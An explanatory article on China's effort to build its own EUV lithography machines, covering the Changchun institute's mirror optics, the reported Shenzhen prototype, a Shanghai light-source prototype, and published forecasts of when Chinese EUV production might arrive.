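# The Changchun Institute of Optics and Forecasts of When China Will Make Its Own EUV Machines

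## EUV machines and what would count as China having one

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chip patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), guided by mirrors in a vacuum. Chipmakers need it for the most advanced processors, including those that train and run AI models. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines. They cost around $250 million each, and the most advanced are roughly the size of a school bus. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, as it confirmed for Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

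In 2019, ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Pressure from Washington stopped the shipment, as Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* recounts, and export controls have since spread to older machines. China is trying to build its own EUV machines, and the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP), a state institute within the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on the mirrors. Published forecasts of when the effort will succeed range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters define success differently.

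### From tin droplet to wafer

The light source in an EUV machine ejects droplets of molten tin about 25 microns across at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a far stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma emits EUV light. The source repeats this 50,000 times a second to make enough light for chip production, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Only about 5 percent of the laser's energy comes out as usable EUV light.

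The collector, a mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight, focuses this light on a point exactly on the border between the source and the rest of the machine (van Gerven, 2017). A stream of gas carries away tin debris that would otherwise soon ruin the collector. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, ASML's sources now typically run for well over a year before needing a new collector. An experimental source can get the physics right and still fall far short of that lifetime.

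Air absorbs EUV light. Glass does too, so the machine uses mirrors where older ones use lenses. After the focal point, the light enters the illuminator, a group of mirrors (four in ASML's standard EUV machines) that shapes the beam and directs it at the mask. The mask, which is also a mirror, carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The light then goes to the projection optics, a set of mirrors that shrinks the pattern and images it onto the wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. The mask and wafer both move during the exposure. The stage under the wafer holds its position to less than a nanometre and corrects it 20,000 times a second.

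Even a very good EUV mirror loses about 30 percent of the light that strikes it. Inside the scanner (the industry's term for an EUV machine), light reflects off four mirrors in the illuminator, then the mask, then six mirrors in the projection optics. After these eleven reflections, only about 2 percent of the light that entered the scanner (0.7 to the eleventh power) reaches the wafer. Weaker light means longer exposures and fewer wafers per hour. Because the losses compound, slightly worse mirrors have the same effect as a much weaker source.

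### What the shorter wavelength buys

A standard formula gives the smallest feature that an optical system can print:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k₁ accounts for everything else in the process, with a floor of 0.25 for a single exposure. The previous generation of machines, immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), prints with 193 nm light through lenses and a layer of water. Its highest NA is 1.35, which ASML's *History* dates to 2007. Dividing 193 by 1.35 gives 143 nm, and ASML puts the smallest feature at 38 nm, so k₁ is already 0.27, close to the floor. A standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nm. Dividing 13.5 by 0.33 gives 41 nm, and the same k₁ would give features of about 11 nm.

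Chipmakers without EUV can still make finer features through multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures or process steps. SMIC makes chips at the 7 nm node this way, using foreign DUV machines it bought before the controls. Node names such as "7 nm" label generations of chip process. A smaller number means denser transistors, though it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports, citing a single source, that China's own immersion DUV machines have only just gone into mass production.

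Each additional patterning step takes time and makes misalignment between layers more likely. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, says that below 7 nm the cost and the loss of usable chips become increasingly difficult to sustain. Density matters for AI because more transistors in the same area do more computation, usually with less electricity per operation. A country confined to DUV can make AI chips, but it gets fewer usable ones from each wafer, and they lag behind the best.

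### Five milestones, and when ASML passed them

"China has EUV" could refer to any of five events, which for ASML lay many years apart.

| Milestone | What it requires | ASML's date |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light | A source that emits light at 13.5 nm | Before 2006, at first under 10 watts |
| Complete prototype | Source, mirrors, mask stage and wafer stage working together in one machine | 2006: two demonstration tools |
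| Working test chips | Circuits printed on the machine that function | 2008 |
| Pre-commercial tools in a chip factory | Complete machines at a chipmaker, for testing and development | 2010: the NXE:3100 |
| Production tools in large-scale use | Chips for sale, in volume, with acceptable yield and running time | 2017: the NXE:3400B ships; 2019: first product on sale; 2020: high-volume manufacturing |

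Most of these dates come from *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), ASML's own history of the project. In 2001 ASML assigned a small group to build a prototype. In 2006 it shipped two, one to the research institute imec in Belgium and one to a state university college in Albany, New York, which made the first full-field test chips in 2008. Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, the year Hofman says work on it began. Using Reuters's date adds five years to the time between prototype and product, which matters to anyone who measures other efforts against ASML's.

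The NXE:3100 reached a Samsung research facility in 2010, but it took nine more years for a phone with EUV-made chips, the Galaxy Note10, to go on sale. The main worry had shifted from the mirrors, which the German optics firm Zeiss had shown it could make, to the light source. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, and customers complained in public that the company kept missing its own schedule. The first machine rated at 125 wafers an hour, the NXE:3400B, shipped in March 2017, according to CDRinfo's *ASML 3400B Production Platform For EUVL Ready For Shipping* (2017). Chipmakers meanwhile had to adapt their masks, coatings and design software to the new light. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production at its 5 nm node, which relies on EUV.

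Neither a machine's label nor its delivery to a factory reliably shows which milestone it has passed. ASML called its 2013 NXE:3300 a production system, six years before any product made with EUV went on sale. A Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia about seeing a lithography machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a much simpler kind than EUV, that still did not work properly after a year at a client's plant.

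Another question is how much of a machine must be made in China for it to count as Chinese. Engineers can assemble a prototype from foreign parts, but maintaining a supply of production tools under export controls requires domestic makers for nearly all the parts or a dependable way around the controls.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen held a Chinese EUV machine. Two people with knowledge of the project said that a team completed it in early 2025 and that it filled nearly an entire factory floor. They said it was generating EUV light but had not produced working chips. The team consisted of former ASML engineers, some working under false names, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The sources thought the job would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

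The parts came from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the final buyer. The machine also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to one of the two people and another source. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. CIOMP's role was to integrate the EUV light into the machine's optical system, according to one source.

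If this account is right, the machine passes the first milestone. Whether it passes the second depends on how strictly one interprets "complete". ASML shipped its two demonstration tools only after they had met targets for full-field imaging and for overlay, which is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the previous one, according to its press release (ASML, 2006). Reuters' sources say the Chinese machine works well enough for testing but its optics still need significant refinement, and they don't mention any printed pattern. The machine may therefore be well short of where ASML was in 2006.

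According to the report, the government aims to make working chips with the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Both years refer to the third milestone, though 2030 is easy to misread as the date when factories will be full of Chinese EUV machines. ASML took eleven years to get from test chips to a commercial product. China knows that it can be done and has people who helped do it, so it could well take less time. But a prototype that depends on salvaged parts is weak evidence that anyone in China can build a second machine, let alone produce them in quantity.

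Reuters relies on unnamed sources for almost every specific claim here: the machine's existence, completion date and condition, the origin of its parts, Huawei's role and both target years. Huawei, CIOMP and the Chinese government did not respond to the agency's questions. The documents that Reuters examined are consistent with a serious EUV programme but do not show a working machine. Government policy papers offer foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Patent filings show that a team led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, submitted eight applications on EUV light sources in 18 months at a Shanghai institute. Auction listings show older ASML lithography equipment for sale in China as late as October 2025.

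A named source, Richard Yu, chairman of Huawei's consumer business, has since confirmed the effort in general terms. In October 2026 he said that China is working on its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). In August, the headline of *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still referred to a prototype that had produced no chips, and no later report of working chips has come to light as of early December 2026. Because the project is so secret, the lack of reports is only modest evidence that it has not produced working chips.

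Looser claims also circulate. In March 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that a Chinese EUV system, whose source makes plasma by electrical discharge, would enter trial production in the third quarter of that year. If it had, China would have passed the second milestone, and perhaps the third, before Reuters' sources described a machine that had made no chips. In June 2026, a rumour spread that one of ASML's own EUV machines was in China, and Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reported the ridicule that followed.

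### Langdao's 15-watt light source

The newest Chinese EUV hardware on public display is a prototype light source from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024 with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. The company showed it at an industrial fair in Shanghai in autumn 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) lists company specifications that include a 1,000-watt laser, conversion of more than 2 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, output above 15 watts and 100 hours of continuous running. Staff at the fair said 90 percent of the components were made in China.

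Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV source would have to be powerful enough, reliable, and not cause too much contamination. ASML's strongest industrial source delivers 600 watts, and the company has demonstrated 1,000, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. Langdao's stated minimum is 15 watts, about a seventeenth of the 250 watts with which ASML made volume production possible. ASML's 250-watt source supported 125 wafers an hour, so if output scaled in proportion to power, 15 watts would support seven or eight. ASML's current machines process about 220 wafers an hour, and the company expects customers to reach around 330 by the end of the decade, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026).

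The Chinese source may have even less than a fortieth of the power of ASML's. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* points out that Langdao's product page does not state where the company measured the output. ASML measures power at the focal point, after the collector's losses. Two percent of 1,000 watts is 20 watts at the plasma, and a collector would have to pass on three quarters of that to deliver 15, which is more than EUV mirrors normally reflect. This suggests, though only weakly because Langdao's figures are lower bounds, that the company measured the output nearer the plasma.

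The reliability figure of 100 hours is about four days, whereas an ASML collector lasts a year or more. The specifications in the news coverage don't include a figure for contamination.

Fifteen watts is still respectable for an early stage. According to ASML's *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award*, the company's engineers began below 10 watts, and WikiChip gives 2 watts for the demonstration tools of 2006, one of which printed the test chips of 2008. A source like Langdao's could therefore be strong enough for the third milestone if someone supplied the rest of the scanner, above all the mirrors, but by itself it counts only towards the first.

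Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, made much the same point to Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. A South Korean firm, Esol, develops EUV sources for inspection equipment, and Ahn said one could truthfully announce that a Korean company had built such a source and printed a pattern with it. That would have little significance for commercial chip production. Ahn also recalled that a Chinese lithography machine of the older 193 nm type attracted attention some years ago, but had not yet heard of it being used in mass production. Langdao's staff expect mass production of the light source alone in three to five years.

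## The Changchun institute's optics and how they enter the estimates

A group of scientists led by Wang Daheng founded CIOMP in 1952 in Changchun, in north-eastern China. The institute developed precision optics for missile guidance, and a company that grew out of it owns the Jilin-1 Earth-observation satellites. CIOMP began working on EUV optics in the 1990s, before SMIC existed. Its most recent complete EUV optic with publicly known measurements dates from 2017. Anyone judging the mirrors in the Shenzhen prototype has to extrapolate from that optic.

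### From 750 nm features to 32 nm lines

In 2002 CIOMP built China's first EUV exposure device. A laser struck a rotating copper target to make the light, and two spherical mirrors shrank the mask's pattern tenfold onto a coated silicon wafer. The institute designed the device to resolve 100 nm features across a field 0.1 mm wide, according to its own account, *极紫外投影光刻原理装置的集成研究* (金, 马 and colleagues, 2002). But the features it printed were 750 nm across, according to *极紫外光刻机曝光系统光学设计研究与进展* (李, 南 and colleagues, 2023), a review of EUV optics from the Beijing Institute of Technology. The CIOMP team blamed its interferometer, an instrument that maps a surface using interference between light waves, because it could not measure the mirrors accurately enough to guide the polishing.

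In 2008 the government's programme for chipmaking equipment added EUV as forward-looking research. CIOMP led the project, with three other Academy institutes and three universities as partners. In June 2017 the project passed final acceptance, the expert review that closes a state project, which meant that it had met its research targets. Its main result was a two-mirror projection optic with a wavefront error below 0.75 nm. Wavefront error is the typical distance (root mean square, or RMS) between the light wave leaving the optics and a perfect one. The team used this optic to print lines 32 nm wide, a first for EUV in China. The project delivered a test bench with a small, stationary exposure field.

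Wang's slides from about 2015, *EUVL Activities in China*, give a lower figure of 0.23 nm for a CIOMP optic with a field of 0.5 by 0.3 mm. They list it beside the aperture and magnification, with no mention of a measurement. Since the limit reported in 2017 was three times as high, 0.23 nm is probably a design value.

### Reflectivity, shape and smoothness

An EUV mirror is a polished base under a coating of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce each other when a molybdenum-silicon pair is about half a wavelength thick. The design for the 2002 device specified pairs 6.70 nm thick on one mirror and 6.63 nm on the other, because light struck the two at different angles. CIOMP could control the thickness only to about 0.1 nm, so it used 6.70 nm for both. The mirrors reflected 60 percent of the light, while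 the best coatings at the time reflected more than 66 percent.

A few points of reflectivity matter a great deal after eleven reflections. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every mirror in one machine reflects 70 percent and every mirror in another reflects 65 percent. The first machine passes about 2.0 percent of the light and the second about 0.9 percent:

$$\frac{0.70^{11}}{0.65^{11}} \approx \frac{0.0198}{0.0088} \approx 2.3$$

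The machine with the weaker mirrors needs about 2.3 times the source power for the same exposure, so it would need around 565 watts where ASML needed 250.

Commentary on the Chinese programme sometimes gives 65 percent as the reflectivity of CIOMP's mirrors, but no known measurement supports that number. 李 and colleagues do use 35 percent as the share of light absorbed when they discuss how EUV optics heat up, but they give it as a general figure for such optics and don't link it to a Changchun mirror.

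Errors in a mirror's shape distort the image. A bump shifts the light wave by twice its height, because the light travels that much less on the way in and again on the way out. The 2002 team calculated that each of its mirrors had to be accurate to about 2 nm between the highest and lowest points, but it could confirm only that they were better than 5 nm.

Roughness is a matter of much smaller bumps, which scatter light out of the beam. Some of the stray light lands on parts of the wafer that should stay dark. For light that strikes the mirror nearly head-on, the share that survives scattering is roughly

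$$e^{-(4\pi\sigma/\lambda)^2}$$

where σ is the RMS roughness and λ the wavelength. To lose less than 10 percent, a mirror needs a roughness of about a fortieth of the wavelength, or a third of a nanometre. CIOMP measured 0.7 nm in 2002.

### How far behind Zeiss the published results are

Zeiss designs and makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines. The table sets its published figures, as 李 and colleagues compiled them, against CIOMP's.

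| Optic | Mirrors | Exposure field | Wavefront error (RMS) | Finest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tool by US laboratories and Zeiss, 2004 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.6 mm | 0.4 nm | 32 nm |
| CIOMP test bench, 2017 | 2 | Small, stationary | Under 0.75 nm | 32 nm |
| Zeiss, for ASML's NXE:3100 | 6 | Full chip field | Under 0.8 nm | 27 nm |
| Zeiss, for the NXE:3300B | 6 | Full chip field | Under 0.4 nm | 22 nm |
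| Zeiss, for the NXE:3400B | 6 | Full chip field | Under 0.2 nm | 13 nm |

The 0.75 nm error of CIOMP's optics can't be compared directly with the similar figure for the NXE:3100, the pre-commercial machine of 2010, because CIOMP's system has only two mirrors and every extra mirror adds error. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so N equal mirrors have √N times the error of one. CIOMP's two mirrors then contribute about 0.53 nm each, and six of them would produce 1.3 nm. That exceeds the 0.96 nm allowed by the Maréchal criterion, a common rule for near-perfect imaging that limits the error to a fourteenth of the wavelength. Zeiss's mirrors for the NXE:3400B contribute about 0.08 nm each, less than a sixth as much. The error of the surface itself is half that, 0.04 nm, which is a fraction of the width of an atom. These numbers are rough, since the published figures are upper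 limits and misalignment between mirrors also contributes.

The gap is wider when field size is considered, because a scanner's optics must stay accurate across a strip 26 mm wide, while CIOMP's test bench exposed a tiny patch. The research tool of 2004 is a fairer comparison, since it also had two mirrors and a small field. It printed the same 32 nm lines thirteen years before CIOMP's bench did, with roughly half the wavefront error.

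CIOMP's designs are much closer. In 2015 its researchers published a six-mirror design with ASML's standard aperture of 0.33 and an error under 0.36 nm, and in 2020 they published another with an error under 0.19 nm. In 2021 they added one for an aperture of 0.55, the value in ASML's newest machines. 李 and colleagues consider Chinese optical design to be at the international level. But a design's error assumes that every mirror is perfect and exactly in place. In 2022 researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology calculated how manufacturing tolerances would affect an optic with an aperture of 0.33. They predicted with 97.7 percent confidence that the error would be under 0.6 nm, three times the limit for the NXE:3400B.

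### From one good mirror to repeatable sets

A laboratory can repeatedly polish and measure a mirror for months, then report the best one it made. But a supplier of production tools has to make six different large mirrors that work together, on schedule, for each machine. Zeiss has done this for hundreds of scanners, making well over a thousand projection mirrors.

Measurement is still much of the difficulty. According to Wang, CIOMP's methods for testing mirror surfaces had errors between 0.1 and 0.8 nm around 2015, too large to verify a surface accurate to 0.04 nm. Engineers measured the mirrors for a later American research tool with results that repeated to within 0.017 nm. Zeiss also needed help with measurement. Semiconductor Digest's *EU partners clarify EUV optics improvements* describes a German project with about €16 million of federal funding, in which Zeiss developed high-accuracy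 measuring systems and a better projection optic, and a Stuttgart institute supplied new optical elements for testing the mirrors. In China, several organisations shared the work. Wang's slides show the National University of Defense Technology polishing, a Shanghai institute measuring the aberrations of whole optics, and CIOMP designing the coatings.

Production also exposes mirrors to far more heat and contamination than a test bench does. The laser in CIOMP's 2002 device delivered about 10 watts, and only a small part of that became EUV light. In a scanner with a source of several hundred watts, the mirrors absorb enough light to warm up and change shape. Tin from the source and carbon from traces of gas settle on them and reduce their reflectivity.

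Recent Chinese papers focus on this contamination. In American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo cites a 2025 simulation of tin building up on collector mirrors and a 2024 study, linked to CIOMP, on detecting carbon films a few nanometres thick from the electrons a mirror emits. Triolo argues that such monitoring helps engineers tell a bad mirror from a dirty one and so learn more from a prototype that runs only part of the time. This work is useful to a team debugging a machine, and its timing fits the reported prototype. The papers don't give a measured wavefront error for a set of six mirrors, and no such measurement from CIOMP is publicly known.

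### The mirrors in the Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' source credited CIOMP with getting EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which required working mirrors aligned in a vacuum. This is weak evidence about image quality, since light can pass through an optic whose wavefront error would blur any useful pattern. Such an error would fit the sources' view that the optics still need refinement.

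The prototype's mirrors are less likely than its other parts to have come from salvaged machines, because the older ASML machines in China use lenses. Zeiss makes its EUV optics in a subsidiary that works exclusively with ASML, and ASML owns 24.9 percent of it, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. American Affairs also considers it unlikely that the team reused EUV-specific parts. So the mirrors are probably Chinese, which would mean China has gone beyond the two-mirror optic of 2017. China started developing projection and illumination optics for apertures of 0.33 and 0.55 that same year, about eight years before the prototype ran. Nobody outside the project can tell how good the results are.

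### What forecasters do with this evidence

The estimate by The Substrate and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, names CIOMP only in a note, as an example of a supplier that grew out of state research instead of commercial production. The optics affect the forecast indirectly, in two ways. First, the forecasters match the whole Shenzhen prototype to a stage in ASML's history, and they choose the demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008 over the NXE:3100 because the prototype relies on foreign parts. Second, they forecast a later date because Chinese suppliers are inexperienced compared with firms like Zeiss. Their choice of the 2006 to 2008 tools is reasonable. CIOMP's published optic would suggest a slightly earlier match, to the research tool of 2004, but that result was eight years old when the prototype ran.

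Triolo gives the institute a larger part. Citing Chinese-language sources, he calls it a "critical coplayer" with Huawei in a national EUV consortium, and he takes the recent growth in publications as confirmation of its role. Publications are decent evidence of effort but poor evidence of performance. The most optimistic account in American Affairs comes from unnamed industry observers, who say the toolmaker SiCarrier has had a prototype since early 2025 and is building a full production process around it. Triolo labels this account unverified. He also dismisses a 2023 post claiming that CIOMP had confirmed an acceptance milestone for a first EUV "unit", with deliveries as early as 2024. The post's only evidence was screenshots of messages between users.

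Whether better mirrors bring a production tool forward depends on what else is late. If teams develop the parts in parallel and then integrate them, the total time is roughly

$$T = \max(T_{\text{source}},\ T_{\text{optics}},\ T_{\text{resist}},\ T_{\text{masks}}) + T_{\text{integration}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optics need six more years, the other parts need five, and integration then takes another five. If work on the optics and the other parts runs in parallel, the total is eleven years. A breakthrough that cuts the optics to three years reduces the total only to ten, because the other parts still take five. If the same scarce engineers had to solve the problems one after another, the breakthrough would save all three years. The AI Futures Project lists whether the work can run in parallel as an open question.

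Progress on the other parts does look slow. Chinese firms hold less than 1 percent of the market for resists, the light-sensitive coatings, even for the two older DUV wavelengths, and according to the AI Futures Project they have barely begun on EUV resists. Making masks requires electron-beam writers, and the leading makers of these are Intel-owned IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare. Triolo found no Chinese supplier with a comparable machine proven in production. Integration is hard to speed up because it depends on running real wafers. For reasons like these, the AI Futures Project advises against giving much weight to one-off announcements.

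Some optics news would still justify changing a forecast. The clearest would be a measured wavefront error below about 0.4 nm across the full field of a complete six-mirror optic from CIOMP, which would match the optics Zeiss built for the NXE:3300 of 2013. A second and third set with similar results would count for more than a better first one, because they would show that the institute can repeat the work. Mirrors that keep their reflectivity through months of exposure to a strong source would also justify a change. A new design, a patent or a record for a single small mirror should barely change the estimate, since CIOMP's designs already match what Zeiss has built.

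## Forecasts of when China will field production EUV machines

Published forecasts of Chinese EUV differ by more than a decade, and few of them concern the same event. Some come from crowds whose members assign probabilities to a fixed question. These include the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) and two questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically* (2023) and *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* (a fab is a chip factory). Others come from analysts, such as those at the bank UBS, whose conclusions appear in The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

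| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd | Nov 2024 | Chinese machines that can process at least 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
| Paul Triolo, American Affairs | Feb 2026 | A working EUV machine | Possibly before 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Mar 2026 | Pre-commercial tools | By 2030 |
| Metaculus crowd | June 2026 | A "fully functional" Chinese machine | Median May 2027 |
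| Metaculus crowd | June 2026 | Volume production with EUV at a Chinese fab | 87% before 2033 |
| AI Futures Project and The Substrate | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm | 2037 to 2044 |
| UBS | Sept 2026 | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | Unlikely within a decade |

### ASML's history as a base rate

The AI Futures Project and The Substrate explain their method in the most detail. They use ASML's history as a base rate, a starting estimate based on how long comparable efforts took. They forecast when Chinese EUV machines will be in large-scale commercial use for chips at the 5 nm node or better, a milestone ASML's machines reached at TSMC in 2020.

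Their industry method compares the whole Chinese industry with the global one. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, when a consortium called EUV LLC formed, so the global industry needed 23 years. Adding 23 years to 2015, when the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set domestic EUV as a goal, gives 2038, and adding them to 2021 gives 2044. The forecasters date the start of serious work to 2021 because Huawei, which had lost access to TSMC in September 2020, was by then backing Chinese toolmakers.

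The forecast date depends heavily on the starting year. China's chip-equipment programme funded EUV research at CIOMP from 2008, and adding 23 years gives 2031. Counting from the institute's 2002 exposure device gives 2025, which has already proved wrong. The forecasters can fairly reply that this early work was research, not product development, and that EUV LLC also built on research from the 1980s. But a government plan isn't product development either, so 2021 is the better of their two starting years.

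Their product method instead matches the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 to a stage in ASML's own development and adds the time that ASML still needed. In general form:

$$\text{production year} = 2025 + \frac{2020 - m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the year when ASML stood where China stood in 2025, and *s* is China's speed relative to ASML's. The forecasters choose 2006 or 2008 for *m*, the years of ASML's demonstration tools, and assume the same speed. That adds 14 or 12 years and gives 2039 or 2037. Other values give quite different dates:

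| Where ASML stood in year *m* | At ASML's pace | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004: before the demonstration tools | 2041 | 2036 | 2033 |
| 2006: demonstration tools shipped | 2039 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 2008: working test chips | 2037 | 2033 | 2031 |
| 2010: pre-commercial NXE:3100 | 2035 | 2032 | 2030 |

Matching the prototype to 2008 is generous, because the Shenzhen machine had printed no working chips when Reuters described it. In *China’s EUV “breakthrough”?*, van Gerven (2025) argues that even "prototype" is too generous a term for a factory-sized machine that emits EUV light, since hundreds of laboratories could produce such light. A match to 2006 or slightly earlier fits the evidence better and, at ASML's pace, puts large-scale production around 2040.

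The forecast also depends on which milestone is used as the endpoint. With the NXE:3400B of 2017 as the endpoint instead of TSMC's 5 nm chips, the same method gives 2034 to 2036.

These estimates rest on one successful precedent. Canon and Nikon also tried to commercialize EUV and failed. Extrapolating only from the success assumes that China will eventually succeed, so it leaves out failure and much longer delays. It also assumes that a follower needs as long as the pioneer did, which biases the estimates toward later dates. One case can't show which bias is larger. The range of 2037 to 2044 reflects only the choice of start dates and matching stages, so it is much narrower than the real uncertainty.

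### Faster or slower than ASML

China already knows which approach works, so it can skip ASML's dead ends. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its plasma before turning to tin, for example. But this knowledge doesn't shorten the work of making tin sources powerful and reliable, which took ASML years.

Experienced engineers probably matter more than published designs. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, seven industry experts rated technical talent as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They rated it about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined, according to the AI Futures Project. In an earlier case, Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, brought engineers with him to SMIC and made the company a global competitor.

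Experts in the same survey estimated when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. Their answers don't give a date for EUV, because a country could be competitive with good DUV machines alone, or could make costly EUV machines for its own fabs without being internationally competitive.

Espionage could also help. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, though ASML said the loss was probably not material to its business. An ASML EUV machine is also rumoured to be in China. According to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, the US Department of Commerce told the company in June 2026 that it suspected a diversion. Chinese engineers could learn from a complete machine how the parts fit together, but not how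 to polish a mirror to a fraction of an atom's width.

The third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before spending on EUV, while Chinese suppliers can rely on the state. Demand is also stronger. ASML's early customers bought tens of machines a year, mainly for smartphone chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks China could want more than 100 a year for AI.

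The main reason to expect a slower pace is that a toolmaker needs a chipmaker's help to finish a scanner. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML and ran its immature machines on real wafers for years. Chinese chipmakers long avoided domestic lithography machines. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on such a machine in its fab. Export controls have made them more willing, but they are less experienced than ASML's partners were. If a fab already loses many chips at an advanced node, its engineers will struggle to tell whether a fault comes from the scanner or from another step. An earlier CSET report listed cooperation between toolmakers and fabs among five things that could speed China up, and found that Chinese toolmakers had trouble getting it. Chinese suppliers of optics, resists and other parts are also weaker than ASML's were.

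China's pace so far looks close to ASML's. ASML set up a team in 2001 and shipped demonstration tools five years later, in 2006. If serious Chinese work began in 2021, the Shenzhen team took about four years to build its less finished machine. ASML's tools then printed test chips within two years, whereas people close to the Chinese project expect that step to take until 2030, five years after the prototype. Either the Chinese team is slower at this stage or its prototype was further behind than ASML's 2006 tools. Both explanations suggest a later date for production.

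Immersion DUV offers an early check on the base-rate method. The AI Futures Project applied the same two methods to domestic immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, and forecast large-scale use between 2032 and 2038. One month later, China was reported to have begun mass production of immersion machines. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) puts planned output at about five machines this year and roughly 20 in 2027, and UBS expects high-volume production between 2028 and 2031. This suggests the base rate may be a few years too slow for DUV. It doesn't refute the forecast, since nobody has reported that these machines can handle 7 nm production, and the planned output is small compared with the roughly 180 DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024. Chinese lithography also has a record of delays. According to Triolo in American Affairs,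 the first domestic 28 nm immersion machine was due in late 2022 and reached SMIC in the summer of 2025.

### What people expect by 2030

Beijing's target of domestic EUV production before 2030 dates back to Made in China 2025. Early in 2026, senior figures from Chinese chip companies and universities described a more modest goal in the journal *Science and Technology Review*. They wrote that China had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, wafer stages and optics, and that it must solve the problem of integrating them during the five-year plan that runs to 2030, according to a news report copied on the forum SemiWiki. For production, they proposed a trial run of an entirely domestic 7 nm line, which can use immersion DUV instead of EUV. This proposal suggests that they did not expect EUV factories by 2030.

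Patel's forecast is compatible with the base rate, although it sounds far more optimistic. According to the AI Futures Project, Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. The project points out that "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. Even if the term requires something like the NXE:3100 of 2010, China would reach that stage between 2027 and 2029 at ASML's pace. A person could therefore agree with Patel about 2030 and still expect volume production around 2040. Patel's colleague Jeff Koch, who set out the tests for a Chinese light source, has given no date.

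Triolo writes in American Affairs that a working EUV machine could arrive sooner than 2030, mainly because work on the light source, optics and resists may be further along than Reuters' sources suggested. In his speculative best case, engineers stabilise a production process during 2026 and Huawei's fabs make limited volumes of chips below 5 nm in 2027. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that engineers have stabilised such a process.

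Triolo's scenarios for 2029 and 2030 are more cautious. In the one he considers most consistent with Huawei's current posture, EUV isn't ready for production by 2030. In another, it is in limited use around 2030, on pilot lines and for selected layers of a chip. In the last, technical setbacks delay any meaningful use until well beyond 2030. None includes high-volume manufacturing by 2030, so he disagrees with the slower forecasts less than the phrase "sooner than 2030" implies.

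Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also expects China to develop its own advanced lithography tools by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. "Advanced lithography" could mean immersion DUV, which China is already producing, rather than EUV. Huang also has an interest in making this prediction, because export controls reduce Nvidia's sales in China and look less useful if China will soon make the machines itself.

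### Analysts who expect a longer wait

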